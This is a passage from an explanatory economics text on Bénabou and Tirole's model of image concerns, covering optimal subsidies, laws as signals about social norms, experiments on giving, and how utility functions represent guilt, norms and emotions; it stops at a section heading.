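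### Subtracting the image gap

Suppose each resident of a town decides whether to plant a tree in their front garden. Planting costs 1 (in hundreds of dollars), and each tree brings the neighbours 0.5. Residents' own value from planting, v, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The image weight, μ, is 0.4. The average v of planters is then 0.5 higher than that of other residents, however many people plant, so the image gap, Δ, is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

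A tree is worth planting if v + 0.5 is at least 1, so half the residents should plant one. The resident with a v of 0.5 gets 0.5 from planting and 0.2 from esteem, so she needs only another 0.3 to cover her cost.

| Subsidy | Lowest v among planters | Share who plant | Net gain to the town, per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.105 |

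The standard subsidy of 0.5 would be right if nobody cared about image. Because residents do care, it draws in an extra fifth of them, those whose v is between 0.3 and 0.5. Their trees cost 1 each but are worth only 0.8 to 1 to them and their neighbours combined, so the town loses an average of 0.1 on each extra tree.

The planter's esteem doesn't count as a benefit to the town because, as in the blood drive, it comes at other people's expense. When the resident with a v of 0.5 starts planting, the other planters lose 0.1 in esteem between them, and so do the residents who don't plant. That adds up to the 0.2 she gains. Her tree therefore gives others 0.5 and takes 0.2 from them, and the best subsidy is the difference:

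best subsidy = ε − Δ

Here ε is the benefit to others, and Δ is the image gap when everyone whose act is worth its cost takes part. If μ were 1.2, the gap would be 0.6 and the town should tax trees by 0.1.

The rule implies that a conspicuous good deed should receive a smaller subsidy than an equally useful one that nobody sees. Tirole and Bénabou suggest that too much money goes to hybrid cars and solar panels, and too little to insulation and efficient furnaces. They would also give donors a smaller tax deduction when a gift brings publicity. This would be hard to administer, but they point out that hospitals and universities have fairly well-established prices for putting a donor's name on a building.

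The example has so far ignored that the taxes funding the subsidy discourage work and cost money to collect. Suppose these effects cost society an extra 20 cents per dollar of subsidy. The best subsidy in the example then falls to about 0.19, and only 39 percent of residents plant. One more tree would now be worth about 1.11 and cost 1, so the town would benefit from any free way to persuade more people to plant.

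### Why the best subsidy for electric cars rises and then falls

In the tree example, the image gap is the same no matter how many people plant trees. If the distribution of v has a single peak, the gap is smallest when acting and abstaining are both common, so that is when the government should subtract the least from the subsidy.

Tirole and Bénabou apply this to electric cars. At first they cost so much that only the most committed environmentalists buy one, and owning one brings honour. As the price falls, ownership becomes ordinary and reveals little about the owner. Eventually nearly everyone has one, and people who still drive petrol cars face stigma.

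The table gives a numerical example in which v follows a bell curve with an average of 2, the image weight is 0.5 and the benefit to others is 1.5. All amounts are in standard deviations of v.

| Extra cost of an electric car | Share who should buy one | Image gap, Δ | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 3% | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| 4.8 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.97 | 0.53 |
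| 1.6 | 97% | 1.17 | 0.33 |

The best subsidy roughly doubles as electric cars become common, then falls back. Governments, by contrast, often subsidise new technologies most generously in the early years. They may have good reasons that the model leaves out, such as helping manufacturers learn to build the cars more cheaply. The image argument shows only that early buyers need less money than one might expect from how few of them there are, because they also get esteem.

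### What a reward reveals about the task

The subsidy rule assumes that people know as much as the government does. If they know less, they may learn something from the size of the subsidy. Bénabou and Tirole first studied this problem in "Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation" (2003), where a manager, parent or teacher knows more than the person she wants to motivate.

Suppose a worker gains 10 if he succeeds at a task, and trying costs him 6. An able worker succeeds 80 percent of the time, so he expects to gain 8 and will try without a bonus. A less able worker succeeds 40 percent of the time, so he expects to gain only 4 and needs a bonus of 5 for success to make trying worthwhile. The manager knows how able the worker is, but the worker has only a rough idea.

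In the equilibrium that Bénabou and Tirole consider most plausible, the manager never offers an able worker a bonus. She sometimes offers a less able worker no bonus either, hoping that he feels confident enough to try. At other times she worries that he has noticed his own weakness, and offers him the bonus of 5. A worker who is offered the bonus therefore knows that he is less able. He tries because the bonus compensates him for the effort, but he will stop if she withdraws it. If he had still thought there was a 60 percent chance that he was able, he would have tried without a bonus.

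The same reasoning applies if the manager knows how unpleasant the task is. Bénabou and Tirole illustrate this with Tom Sawyer, who makes other boys pay to whitewash a fence and so convinces them that the work must be fun.

In this model a larger reward still produces more effort while it lasts, but the damage comes later. This fits a well-known experiment in which Edward Deci paid some students to work on a puzzle. In a later free period, these students played with it less than the unpaid students did. In Switzerland, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in areas that might receive a nuclear waste facility, and support fell by half when the survey mentioned compensation. People may have concluded that the facility was more dangerous than they had thought, but they may also have disliked taking money for doing their civic duty.

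A reward is bad news for the recipient only if the person offering it knows something the recipient doesn't and has more reason to offer it when that information is unfavorable. The first condition is more likely to hold for a pupil or a new employee than for someone in a standard job. The second makes rewards look less effective than they are. If managers give bonuses mainly to people who would otherwise not try, an outsider who compares bonuses with results may conclude that bonuses reduce effort.

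### Laws as evidence about other people

A government may also know more than its citizens about how many people evade tax or how much harm a pollutant does. Citizens can then learn about their society from its laws. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law, and have used it to argue for both harsher and milder penalties. Bénabou and Tirole try to work out when each is right.

If incentives cost society nothing, the government can choose a subsidy that gets exactly the right number of people to act. Anything that made more people act would be harmful, so the government has no reason to use incentives to influence beliefs. When incentives are costly, too few people act, as in the tree example, so the government would like people to believe whatever makes them most willing to act. The table shows what happens when the government knows more than they do about one feature of society.

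| What the government knows more about | What it would like people to believe | What happens to the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| How public-spirited people are, when most people act | That they are very public-spirited | The government makes it weaker |
| How much good the act does | That it does a lot of good | The government makes it stronger |
| How public-spirited people are, when few people act | That they are not very public-spirited | No incentive can fully reveal the truth |
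| How closely people judge one another | That they judge one another closely | It is the same whatever the government knows |

In the first row, abstaining brings more stigma in a more public-spirited society, so the government can offer a smaller incentive. A low subsidy for recycling is therefore a sign that nearly everyone recycles. This sign is credible because a government that pays many recyclers saves more by cutting the subsidy than one that pays few.

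Citizens work all this out, so nobody is fooled. A government that knows its society is public-spirited must offer a smaller incentive than it would if everyone already knew this, because people would take a larger one as a sign that their society is less public-spirited. As a result, fewer people recycle than if the government could prove how many already do.

This argument concerns rewards and may not apply to punishments that are costly to impose. A law-abiding society has fewer offenders to punish, so its government saves less by being lenient. Bénabou and Tirole note that the costs take a different form in this case, but they don't work out what that means for leniency as a signal.

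In the second row, a very harmful pollutant warrants a high tax even if everyone knows how harmful it is. A government that wants people to take the harm seriously sets the tax even higher. The extra tax works only if people's motivation depends on how much good they do, not just on a fixed warm glow.

The third row covers admirable acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. The government would like people to think such acts are rare, because rare acts bring more honour. Low pay would suggest this, but a government that expected many donors would save the most by paying little, so it would copy a government that expected few. In the fourth row, every government would like people to believe that their neighbours are watching closely. Since esteem sums to zero, what a government gains or loses from an incentive doesn't depend on whether this is true, so people can't infer it from the incentive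 the government chooses.

What people learn from one law may affect how they behave elsewhere. Heavy penalties for tax evasion can suggest that people are generally selfish, which weakens norms the government has no incentives to support, such as helping neighbours. Tirole and Bénabou think this helps explain why the public often resists economists' proposals to put a price on things. They cite a field experiment by Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), who attached flyers to parked bicycles. About a third of the owners threw the flyer on the ground when the nearby wall was clean, compared with two thirds when it had graffiti. The owners who saw graffiti may have concluded that people there don't care about the place, or just that nobody would catch them.

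Tirole and Bénabou explain the rejection of cruel punishments in a similar way. Flogging is cheaper than prison, but most people dislike thinking that they live among cruel people. A government can therefore make its citizens happier by choosing a more expensive punishment that shows they are not cruel, even if it doesn't deter crime any better.

### Telling people the facts

A government that wants people to know how well others behave could also publish the figures. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a well-meaning government will be tempted to publish only good news. Suppose it only sometimes has reliable figures. It will release them if they encourage people to act, and otherwise claim to have none. Citizens who understand this will treat that claim as a bad sign. The more likely they think it is that the government has figures, the worse the claim looks, and the more often the government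 has to publish.

Publishing facts helps most when people misjudge one another. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people follow a norm that few of them privately support, because each assumes that the others support it. For example, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that men in Saudi Arabia substantially underestimated how many other men in their social network approved of wives working outside the home. When the researchers corrected this mistake, more men became willing to let their wives work.

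Accurate information can also weaken a good norm. In a study by Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin (2020), Americans who came to believe that Donald Trump was popular in their area became more willing to donate to an anti-immigrant organisation. Both studies fit the model, since people changed their behaviour when they learned what others thought. But the information came from researchers, who had no obvious reason to hide bad news. People might be less likely to believe a government.

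### Do people learn about norms from laws?

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) provides the clearest laboratory evidence. The experimenters put 102 students into groups of three and gave each student 20 points to keep or contribute to a common fund. Each point in the fund paid half a point to every member, so a student gained 10 points by contributing nothing instead of everything. A "mild law" fined students for contributing less than the full 20 points, but the fine was only 4 points, too little to deter a selfish player. A "severe law" set the fine at 14 points. In some groups the experimenters imposed the law, while in others the students voted on it. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the maximum.

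| | No law | Mild law | Severe law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law imposed by experimenters | 30 | 38 | 93 |
| Students voted on a mild law | 22 (if they rejected it) | 64 (if they accepted it) | – |
| Students voted on a severe law | 15 (if they rejected it) | – | 96 (if they accepted it) |

The mild law had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but it worked fairly well when students chose it. This was not just because cooperative students voted for it, since even those who voted against it contributed 68 percent if it passed and 23 percent if it failed. Students also expected much more from the others if they had voted for the law. The published version of the study, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reaches the same conclusion.

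The experiment shows that a law can change behaviour by changing what people expect others to do. It is weaker evidence for the image model, because choices were anonymous and each student played only once. Tyran and Feld explain the result by conditional cooperation, meaning that people contribute if they expect others to. The students also learned from each other's votes, not from a lawmaker who knew more than they did.

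An experiment by Roberto Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele (2013) comes closer to that situation. As Tirole and Bénabou describe it, pairs of players sometimes faced large penalties for low effort. Effort rose when the experimenters imposed the penalties. But when a third party who had seen the players' earlier choices imposed them, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less. The argument for milder laws predicts this result, since people took a harsh penalty as evidence that others had behaved badly.

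Outside the laboratory, a strict law can have the opposite effect. Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2021), in *How laws affect the perception of norms*, studied the lockdown that Boris Johnson announced in Britain on 23 March 2020. They compared survey answers before and after the announcement with answers on the same days in other countries. The lockdown raised people's estimates of how many compatriots supported a general curfew by about 14 percentage points. The increase was 13 points for closing shops, 7 for avoiding gatherings and 3 for not shaking hands.

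People's own opinions hardly changed. Before the lockdown, they had underestimated how much others supported most of these measures, and afterwards their estimates were more accurate. The police also enforced the lockdown lightly, issuing fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, compared with more than a million in France. Tirole and Bénabou therefore attribute the fall in movement to the change in perceived norms. But Galbiati and colleagues say they can't directly link the two with their data, and people may have stayed at home because the announcement convinced them that the virus was dangerous.

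The lockdown doesn't contradict the argument for milder laws, because people learned from it that others approved of staying at home, not that others were already doing so. A democratic government is unlikely to ban something most voters want to do, so a strict law can be evidence of public support. The model has no elections, so it leaves out this kind of evidence.

Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger (2023) studied laws that set a threshold, such as speed limits and the age of consent. They found that the stigma of driving fast jumps at the legal limit, although a driver slightly over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one slightly under it. If people judged drivers only by the danger, stigma should rise smoothly with speed, so the law itself seems to affect how people judge an act.

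Laws may also weaken social pressure. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) reports an experiment in which legal penalties partly replaced people's own efforts to punish offenders. Mild laws were still beneficial overall because they increased compliance and lowered enforcement costs. The subsidy rule assumes that the image weight is fixed. If people judge one another less when the law punishes offenders, a government should subtract less from the subsidy.

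### Whose utility should count

In the basic model, the subsidy rule holds even if the government should not count the pleasure people get from looking better than their neighbours. Esteem sums to zero, so the town's total is the same whether it counts esteem or not. Either way, the town does best when half the residents plant, and it needs a subsidy of only 0.3 because esteem supplies the other 0.2. Counting esteem does matter if a loss of esteem hurts more than an equal gain pleases, as Butera and colleagues' field experiment suggests. The planner must then decide whether to treat hurt pride as a harm.

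The decision to count v, the satisfaction people get from doing good, matters much more. Bénabou and Tirole count it but acknowledge that economists disagree about whether to. They say their results don't depend on it, except for which acts count as too common or too rare. In the tree example, however, leaving v out changes the best policy completely. Each tree then costs 1 and brings a benefit of only 0.5, so nobody should plant one. The best policy becomes a tax of 0.2, which is just enough to deter even the keenest resident.

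The rule also assumes that a subsidy always increases participation. If people differ in how much they value money, as in the 2006 model, a subsidy may not raise it, and subtracting Δ would not correct for that.

The theory of expressive law may have a more serious problem. In the model, people are unsure about only one thing at a time, so they know how to interpret a light penalty. In practice, they could take a small fine for littering to mean that hardly anyone litters, which would make them more careful, or that litter does little harm, which would make them less careful. Parents in Haifa may instead have concluded from the small day-care fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Lobbying makes laws even harder to interpret, because a small fine may only reflect the offenders' influence. Bénabou and Tirole leave competition between interest groups to future work.

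## Other ways to write norms and feelings into utility

The subsidy rule in "Laws and Norms" subtracts the image gap because one person's gain in esteem is another's loss. If residents planted trees for a warm glow instead, their extra satisfaction would not take anything from others, and the government would have no reason to subtract it. The choice of term therefore affects the subsidy as well as the account of people's motives. Economists have proposed many terms, which can be compared using one small decision.

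### Ten dollars and a stranger

In a dictator game, a student divides $10 with an anonymous stranger, who can't refuse. If she cares only about money, her utility from giving d dollars is 10 − d, so she gives nothing. In practice, people give 20 to 30 percent on average. Each theory explains this by adding a term to the utility function.

Some terms depend only on outcomes, meaning who ends up with how much. Andreoni's warm glow is one, because it counts the dollars in her own gift. A simple version is

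(10 − d) + b√d,

where b is the strength of the glow. She gives b²/4 dollars, which is $4 if b is 4 and $1 if b is 2.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) assume that people dislike unequal payoffs. For gifts of up to $5, her utility is

(10 − d) − β(10 − 2d).

The parameter β measures her dislike of being ahead, which economists often read as guilt. A second parameter, α, measures her dislike of being behind, or envy, and matters here only if she gives away more than half. Each dollar she gives costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so she gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

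Steven Levitt and John List (2007) subtract a moral penalty for the act itself from a person's utility. The penalty rises with the harm the act does to others, the strength of the rules against it, and how closely anyone is watching. Levitt and List don't specify the penalty's functional form, so their model predicts only that the person will give more when someone is watching or when the rules are stricter.

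Another approach is to put a stated norm into the function. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, use

V(10 − d) + τN(d).

V is the value of the money she keeps. N(d) is people's general view of how socially appropriate her gift is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and τ is how much she cares about that view. To measure N, the researchers ask other people to rate every possible gift and pay them for matching the other raters. Raters therefore have a reason to report what they think others believe rather than their own beliefs.

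George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton (2000) tie the norm to identity. In their model, a person's utility depends on what people in her social category are supposed to do. Keeping the money may trouble a student who thinks of herself as charitable, while giving it away may trouble one who thinks of herself as a shrewd trader.

The remaining terms depend on beliefs. In the guilt model of Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg (2007), which Chang and Smith, in *Social Emotions and Psychological Games*, set out for a general reader, people feel guilty when someone gets less than he expected because of them. If she thinks the stranger expects e dollars, her utility is

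(10 − d) − φ × max(e − d, 0),

where φ is her sensitivity to guilt. She gives exactly e if φ is above 1, and nothing if it is below.

In Bernheim's 1994 theory of conformity, a person cares about what others believe about her. People differ in what they would like to do, but everyone admires those whose tastes are in the middle. People with moderate tastes all choose the same action so that nobody takes them for extremists, while people with extreme tastes choose differently. James Andreoni and Bernheim later applied the idea to dividing money, where observers admire fairness. Someone who gives $4.90 out of $10 would look less fair than the people who give $5, so many people who would privately like to give less give exactly half.

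| Added term | What it depends on | Free parameters | Predicted gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | Outcomes | b and the shape of the curve | Any amount, whoever is watching |
| Inequity aversion | Outcomes | α, β | Half or nothing |
| Moral cost | The act and its setting | The whole cost function | More when someone is watching |
| Rated appropriateness | A stated norm | τ (raters supply N) | Depends on the ratings |
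| Identity | A norm for her social group | Her group, its rules, the cost of breaking them | Whatever her group requires, if she cares enough |
| Guilt aversion | What she thinks the stranger expects | φ (researchers can ask about e) | What the stranger expects, or nothing |
| Conformity | What others infer about her | The admired type, the value of admiration | The same amount for many people |
| Image reward | What others infer about her | v_a, v_y and the image weights | More when someone is watching, less credit if she is paid |

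We can't tell from average gifts which of these terms is right, because almost any of them can produce those averages. The distribution of gifts is a little more informative. In one experiment with 40 students, 30 percent gave half, 33 percent gave nothing, and the rest gave amounts in between. Inequity aversion explains only the two peaks, while warm glow explains the amounts in between but not why there is a peak at exactly half.

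### Leaving quietly

That experiment had a second stage, which separates the theories much better. After the students had chosen their gifts, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, offered each of them the option to take $9 and leave instead. The stranger would then get nothing but would never learn that there had been $10 to divide.

No theory based on outcomes alone can explain why anyone would accept $9 to leave the game. A selfish student could keep $10 by staying, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of the 40 students left, including two who had planned to keep everything.

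Guilt aversion explains why both kinds of student leave. If the stranger never hears of the game, he expects nothing, so the student feels no guilt about leaving with $9. Suppose that if she stayed, he would expect $4. With φ at 1.5, she would give him $4 and keep $6. With φ at 0.5, she would keep all $10 but feel $2 worth of guilt, for a net of $8. She does better by leaving in both cases.

Bénabou and Tirole's image reward gives the same answer if the stranger is the audience, since he can't think badly of her for a choice he doesn't know about, but a different answer if the audience is her own later self, who will remember that she left.

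In another version, the stranger never learned about the game whatever the student did, and any gift arrived as part of his pay for a separate task. Only one student paid $1 to leave. If people had left the original game to avoid a difficult moral choice, they should have left this one too. The result suggests that they left because they cared about what the stranger believed.

Dana and colleagues compare leaving to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 experiment in which a caller whose voice suggested he was African American told white Americans that he had used his last dime to dial a wrong number and needed a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

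But concern about the stranger's beliefs can be only part of the explanation. If guilt were the only reason to share, every student who planned to give more than $1 would have taken the $9. About two thirds of those who had planned to give something stayed and gave it. Some of them presumably cared about the stranger's payoff. This is why most theories of belief keep a term for generosity, as Bénabou and Tirole do with v_a.

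Krupka and Weber's formula also explains why people leave the game, because their raters considered leaving far less inappropriate than keeping everything. Suppose raters score keeping everything at −0.8, giving half at 0.9 and leaving at −0.1, and that τ is 3 and money counts at face value. If those are her only options, keeping everything is worth 7.6 to her, giving half 7.7 and leaving 8.7. She therefore gives half if she has to play, and leaves if she can. But to explain why almost nobody left the secret game, Krupka and Weber would need new ratings in which keeping secret money is not much worse than leaving. The belief-based theories explain both results with the same numbers.

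### Hiding behind chance, and other tests

A quiet exit removes both the stranger's expectations and his opinion of the student, so it can't show which she cares about. Andreoni and Bernheim separated the two by sometimes letting chance replace the student's choice with a gift close to zero. The stranger saw how much he got but not whether the student or chance had decided it. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* reports that many students then chose exactly the amount that chance would have imposed.

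Theories of image predict this. Everyone may agree that half is fair, but the stranger can't infer much about a student who could have been unlucky. Inequity aversion predicts no change, because a student's choice affects payoffs only when it is implemented, and those payoffs are the same as before. The simple guilt model doesn't predict the clustering either, since the student disappoints the stranger just as much whether or not he knows she is responsible. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's second version, "guilt from blame", she feels guilty only if she thinks he holds her responsible. This version can explain the result, but here it is hard to distinguish from a concern for image.

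Adding an option can also change what people do. In an experiment by List, dictators with $10 faced recipients with $5 and could give up to $5. About 70 percent gave something, most often $2.50. When List also let them take $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared, and the most common choice was to give nothing. Only 20 percent took the dollar, so the option also changed the behaviour of people who didn't use it. Krupka and Weber's raters thought giving nothing was less inappropriate when taking was possible. One reason, according to the image model, is that the most selfish people now take, so someone who gives nothing no longer looks like one of them.

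The image model predicts behavior less well when only the starting division of money changes. Krupka and Weber gave each player $5 and let the dictator give or take, so the possible final divisions were the same as in the ordinary dictator game. People were more generous, and raters thought taking money was worse than failing to give it. The 2006 utility function does not depend on who held the money first. But several other experiments have not found this difference, so it is only weak evidence against the function.

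Information about a norm seems to affect behaviour mainly when others are watching. In an experiment by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness, dictators received advice from third parties about what people in general would approve of. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reports that this advice made them more generous only if their choices were public. That is hard to explain if people have a fixed taste for appropriate behaviour, as τ implies, but it fits a model in which visibility multiplies the norm's effect.

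People still give in private. Capraro and colleagues found that asking people what they personally thought was morally right made them more generous in an anonymous game. Capraro and Perc conclude that people mainly follow their own standards, and they replace N with each person's rating of the act. Self-image could also explain the increase in generosity, because someone who has just said that sharing is right has less excuse for keeping the money.

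Beliefs also matter if the stranger can refuse the division and leave both players with nothing. People refuse an offer of $2 out of $10 more often when the other player could have split the money equally than when the alternative was to offer nothing. Inequity aversion doesn't account for this difference, because it predicts that the stranger will refuse the $2 whenever α is above one third, whatever else the other player could have offered.

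Chang and Smith describe a model of anger that can account for this. A player is frustrated if the best he can still get is less than he expected, and the more frustrated he is, the more he gains by hurting the other player. If he expected $4, the offer of $2 leaves him $2 short, and he refuses if his sensitivity to anger is above one eighth. If he expected only $1, he is not frustrated and accepts.

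### Letting society decide what looks good

None of these experiments pays people for giving. When there is a reward, Bénabou and Tirole assume that seeming to want it always makes a giver look worse. But that may depend on the reward, since a donor who accepts a day off work may seem reasonable even in a country where accepting cash seems greedy.

*Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior*, which first appeared in 2021, builds this into the 2006 model. Its direct benefits and costs are much the same as before, except that a reward is simply offered or not. The image reward becomes

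x[S_a γ_a E(v_a | a, y) + S_y γ_y E(v_y | a, y)].

The new parameters, S_a and S_y, lie between −1 and 1. S_a measures how a society judges people who seem generous, and S_y measures how it judges people who seem to want the reward. The original model is the case where S_a is 1 and S_y is −1. If S_y is positive, people think better of someone who seems to want the reward. If S_a is negative, looking generous is a disadvantage, as it might be among people who think giving money away is foolish.

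Mathematically, S_y and γ_y could be a single number that can be negative. They are separate because γ_y describes a person and S_y describes a society, so researchers can measure S_y by asking other people.

In the paper's simulations, generosity and the taste for the reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulations set S_a to zero to isolate the effect of S_y. Compared with a neutral norm, a negative S_y reduces the number of givers and a positive one increases it.

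To see how large the effect can be, suppose giving costs 0.3, everyone can see who gives, and γ_y is 2. Without a reward, the 70 percent of people whose v_a is above 0.3 give. The table shows what happens with a reward.

| Norm about wanting the reward, S_y | Image reward for giving | Share who give |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.67 | 53% |
| −0.5 | −0.36 | 78% |
| 0 | 0 | 96% |
| +0.5 | +0.50 | 100% |

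The same reward can therefore reduce giving in one country and lead everyone to give in another. In this example, the reward reduces giving only if S_y is below about −0.7, so mild disapproval isn't enough.

The simulations focus on S_y because a reward changes people's apparent taste for money more than their apparent generosity. In the example with S_y at zero, the reward narrows the difference in average generosity between givers and non-givers from 0.50 to 0.42, and raises the difference in their average taste for the reward from zero to 0.42.

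### Testing the norm parameters

If the extension is right, a reward should work better where people approve of it. The paper tested this with the 28-country survey on blood donation, measuring the norm by the share of people in each country who considered a reward acceptable. On average, 43 percent accepted time off for blood donors, but only 15 percent accepted money. Graf, in *Incentivising Blood Donation*, reports that acceptance of money ranged from roughly 10 percent in countries such as France to 40 percent in countries such as Bulgaria.

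The prediction held for time off. In countries where blood donors could get time off, people were more likely to have given blood if their country approved of the reward. Where approval was low, they were less likely to have given than similar people in countries with no such reward.

The prediction failed for money. People in countries that approved of payment were more likely to have donated, whether or not their country paid donors. Graf describes the negative association between payment and donation as weaker where norms favoured payment more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only four countries offered all their donors valuable financial rewards, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

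Even the result for time off has a weakness. The pattern was the same among people without a job, who can't benefit from time off work. The paper suggests this is because the survey asked whether people had ever given blood, so some may have had a job when they did. But the pattern could also mean that approval of time off goes with something else that encourages donation, such as respect for donors. Causation could also run from policy to norm, if people come to accept a reward because their country has long offered it.

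No test on new data seems to have followed, and the version published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2023 uses the same survey. Graf, Oteng-Attakora and colleagues (2024), in *Blood Donor Incentives across 63 Countries*, found that half the countries they surveyed use some high-value incentive, despite World Health Organization guidelines. That gives researchers more variation to study, but it doesn't show whether norms determine which incentives work. An experiment could test this by truthfully telling some potential donors that most people approve of a reward and then offering it.

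### Guilt and virtue by design

The extension takes norms as given, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's model the credit for an act depends on who else does it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* (2007) takes a third approach, in which society deliberately instils guilt and virtue, for example through parents and schools, and chooses how much to attach to each kind of act.

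Suppose society could teach everyone to feel $6 worth of guilt for keeping more than half of the $10. Keeping everything would then be worth $4 and sharing equally $5, so everyone would share and nobody would feel guilty. Society could get the same result by teaching people to feel $6 worth of virtue when they share, but then everyone would have to feel it.

This difference matters if people have a limited capacity for such feelings. Guilt is then better suited to acts that nearly everyone will avoid, and feelings of virtue to good deeds that only a few people will do, because each feeling then arises rarely. Teaching is also imprecise, since a child who learns to feel guilty about lying may feel guilty about harmless lies too. Society therefore has to weigh the benefits of a rule against the cases where the feeling is misplaced.

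Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar division, with stigma enforcing respectable acts and honour rewarding admirable ones, but without anyone planning it. The two accounts make different predictions, though. Guilt learned in childhood should work without an audience, regardless of how many others share, and should persist when people are paid for the act, unless the lesson made an exception for paid work. The image reward depends on the audience, on how many others share, and on payment.

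### Can an added term explain anything?

A critic could object that an economist can explain any behavior by adding a term for liking it. Identity is the clearest example. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* notes that Akerlof and Kranton's function is consistent with all seven of the experimental patterns it reviews, as long as identity includes a tendency to follow norms. But with that assumption, the function would also have been consistent with the opposite patterns if the norms had been different.

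A theory can also fit well because it rules out very little. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found that narrow self-interest could explain 68 percent of choices in a set of dictator games, inequity aversion 75 percent, and a concern for everyone's payoff 97 percent. In the last theory, the weight on the other player's payoff can be almost any positive number and can change depending on who is ahead.

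One answer is to penalise theories for each extra parameter. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 476 utility functions this way. They asked 73 students to predict one another's choices between randomly generated pairs of payoffs. The best function still had seven parameters, including separate ones for altruism, envy and guilt. On average, the students were estimated to weight their own payoff about three times as heavily as the other person's, and about 27 percent put a negative weight on the other person's.

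In this kind of game, these parameters improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalties for adding them. But the comparison includes only models that depend on payoffs, so even the best of them can't explain why anyone would pay $1 to leave quietly.

A better answer is to ask whether a term predicts a reversal that nobody used to fit it. Krupka and Weber designed their method with this in mind, because economists had usually brought in norms after the fact to explain odd results. Their raters don't play the game that the ratings help to predict. Krupka and Weber used the ratings to explain changes in behaviour in their own experiment and in earlier ones by others. In each case, people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate, so their concern for norms was fairly stable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination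 games*, found that the ratings hardly depended on whether the rater was a dictator, a recipient or an outsider, so they don't seem to be excuses that dictators make for themselves.

Krupka and Weber's method needs new ratings for every situation, so on its own it can't explain why adding an option to take money makes keeping money more acceptable. It can also fail to predict the choices of people who disagree with the majority. A vegan may know that most people see nothing wrong with a $5 steak and still pay $10 for a vegan meal.

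Bénabou and Tirole's image term requires no ratings. It implies that people give more in public and that paying them has less effect there, and the Princeton experiment found this weaker effect of pay. If researchers don't measure how much people care about image, they can attribute any difference between two groups to image concerns. The extension adds two more parameters, which would make this problem worse if researchers chose S_y after seeing how a reward had worked. The European study instead took S_y from a survey, so it could test the theory's predictions, and the one for money failed.

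## Whether an added term captures an emotion

Bénabou and Tirole's equations are the same whether people want esteem for its own sake or for its practical uses, so the equations alone can't show that the image reward is a feeling. Someone who treats it as a model of pride, shame and guilt needs a further argument, which might go like this:

1. These emotions feel good or bad.
2. People foresee the feeling when they choose.
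3. They trade the foreseen feeling against money at a steady rate.
4. So an economist can model the emotion as one more reward, added to the others.

The first premise is the least controversial, but it leaves out what an emotion inclines people to do. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, so a number that measures only how bad each one feels can't explain why anger inclines people to attack and fear inclines them to run away.

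### Feelings that people foresee

Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, distinguish the emotions people expect from those they feel while choosing. Suppose a fundraiser asks a woman for $5 at her front door. She may predict that she will feel guilty that evening if she refuses. This guilt is an *expected* emotion, which she does not yet feel. A photograph of a hungry child may also give her a pang of guilt straight away. That pang is an *immediate* emotion, and psychologists call it "integral" because it comes from thinking about the decision. If she is still angry about an argument at work, her anger is also immediate, but "incidental", because it has nothing to do with the charity.

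An added term suits expected emotions well, since she can weigh the guilt she expects against the $5. Integral emotions fit less easily. The pang might tell her how guilty she would feel later, but she learns something from it only if she doesn't fully know her own tastes, and economists usually assume that people do. Even in Bénabou and Tirole's self-image model, people know their motives when they choose and forget them only later.

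An added term doesn't capture incidental emotions. If an argument at work changes a donor's answer, she is responding to something other than the consequences of giving or refusing. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study by David Hirshleifer and Tyler Shumway (2003), which found that stock returns in 26 countries were higher when the weather was sunnier than usual for the season. Investors may have mistaken their good mood for good economic prospects, and donors might make a similar mistake. The model can treat such influences as noise if they differ from donor to donor, but bad weather affects a whole town at once.

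The second premise also requires people to predict their feelings fairly accurately. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2004) asked passengers leaving a subway station to imagine missing a train by one minute or by five. The passengers expected to feel more regret if they missed it by one minute. But among people who had just missed a train, regret didn't depend on how narrowly they missed it. A later study suggested that the passengers had not realised how quickly they would stop blaming themselves.

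If people overestimate guilt in the same way, the model can still predict what they do, because they act on the guilt they expect. But it will overstate how much they suffer. For example, part of the cost that DellaVigna, List and Malmendier attributed to refusing a fundraiser could be guilt that people expect but don't feel.

### Feelings that change the exchange rate

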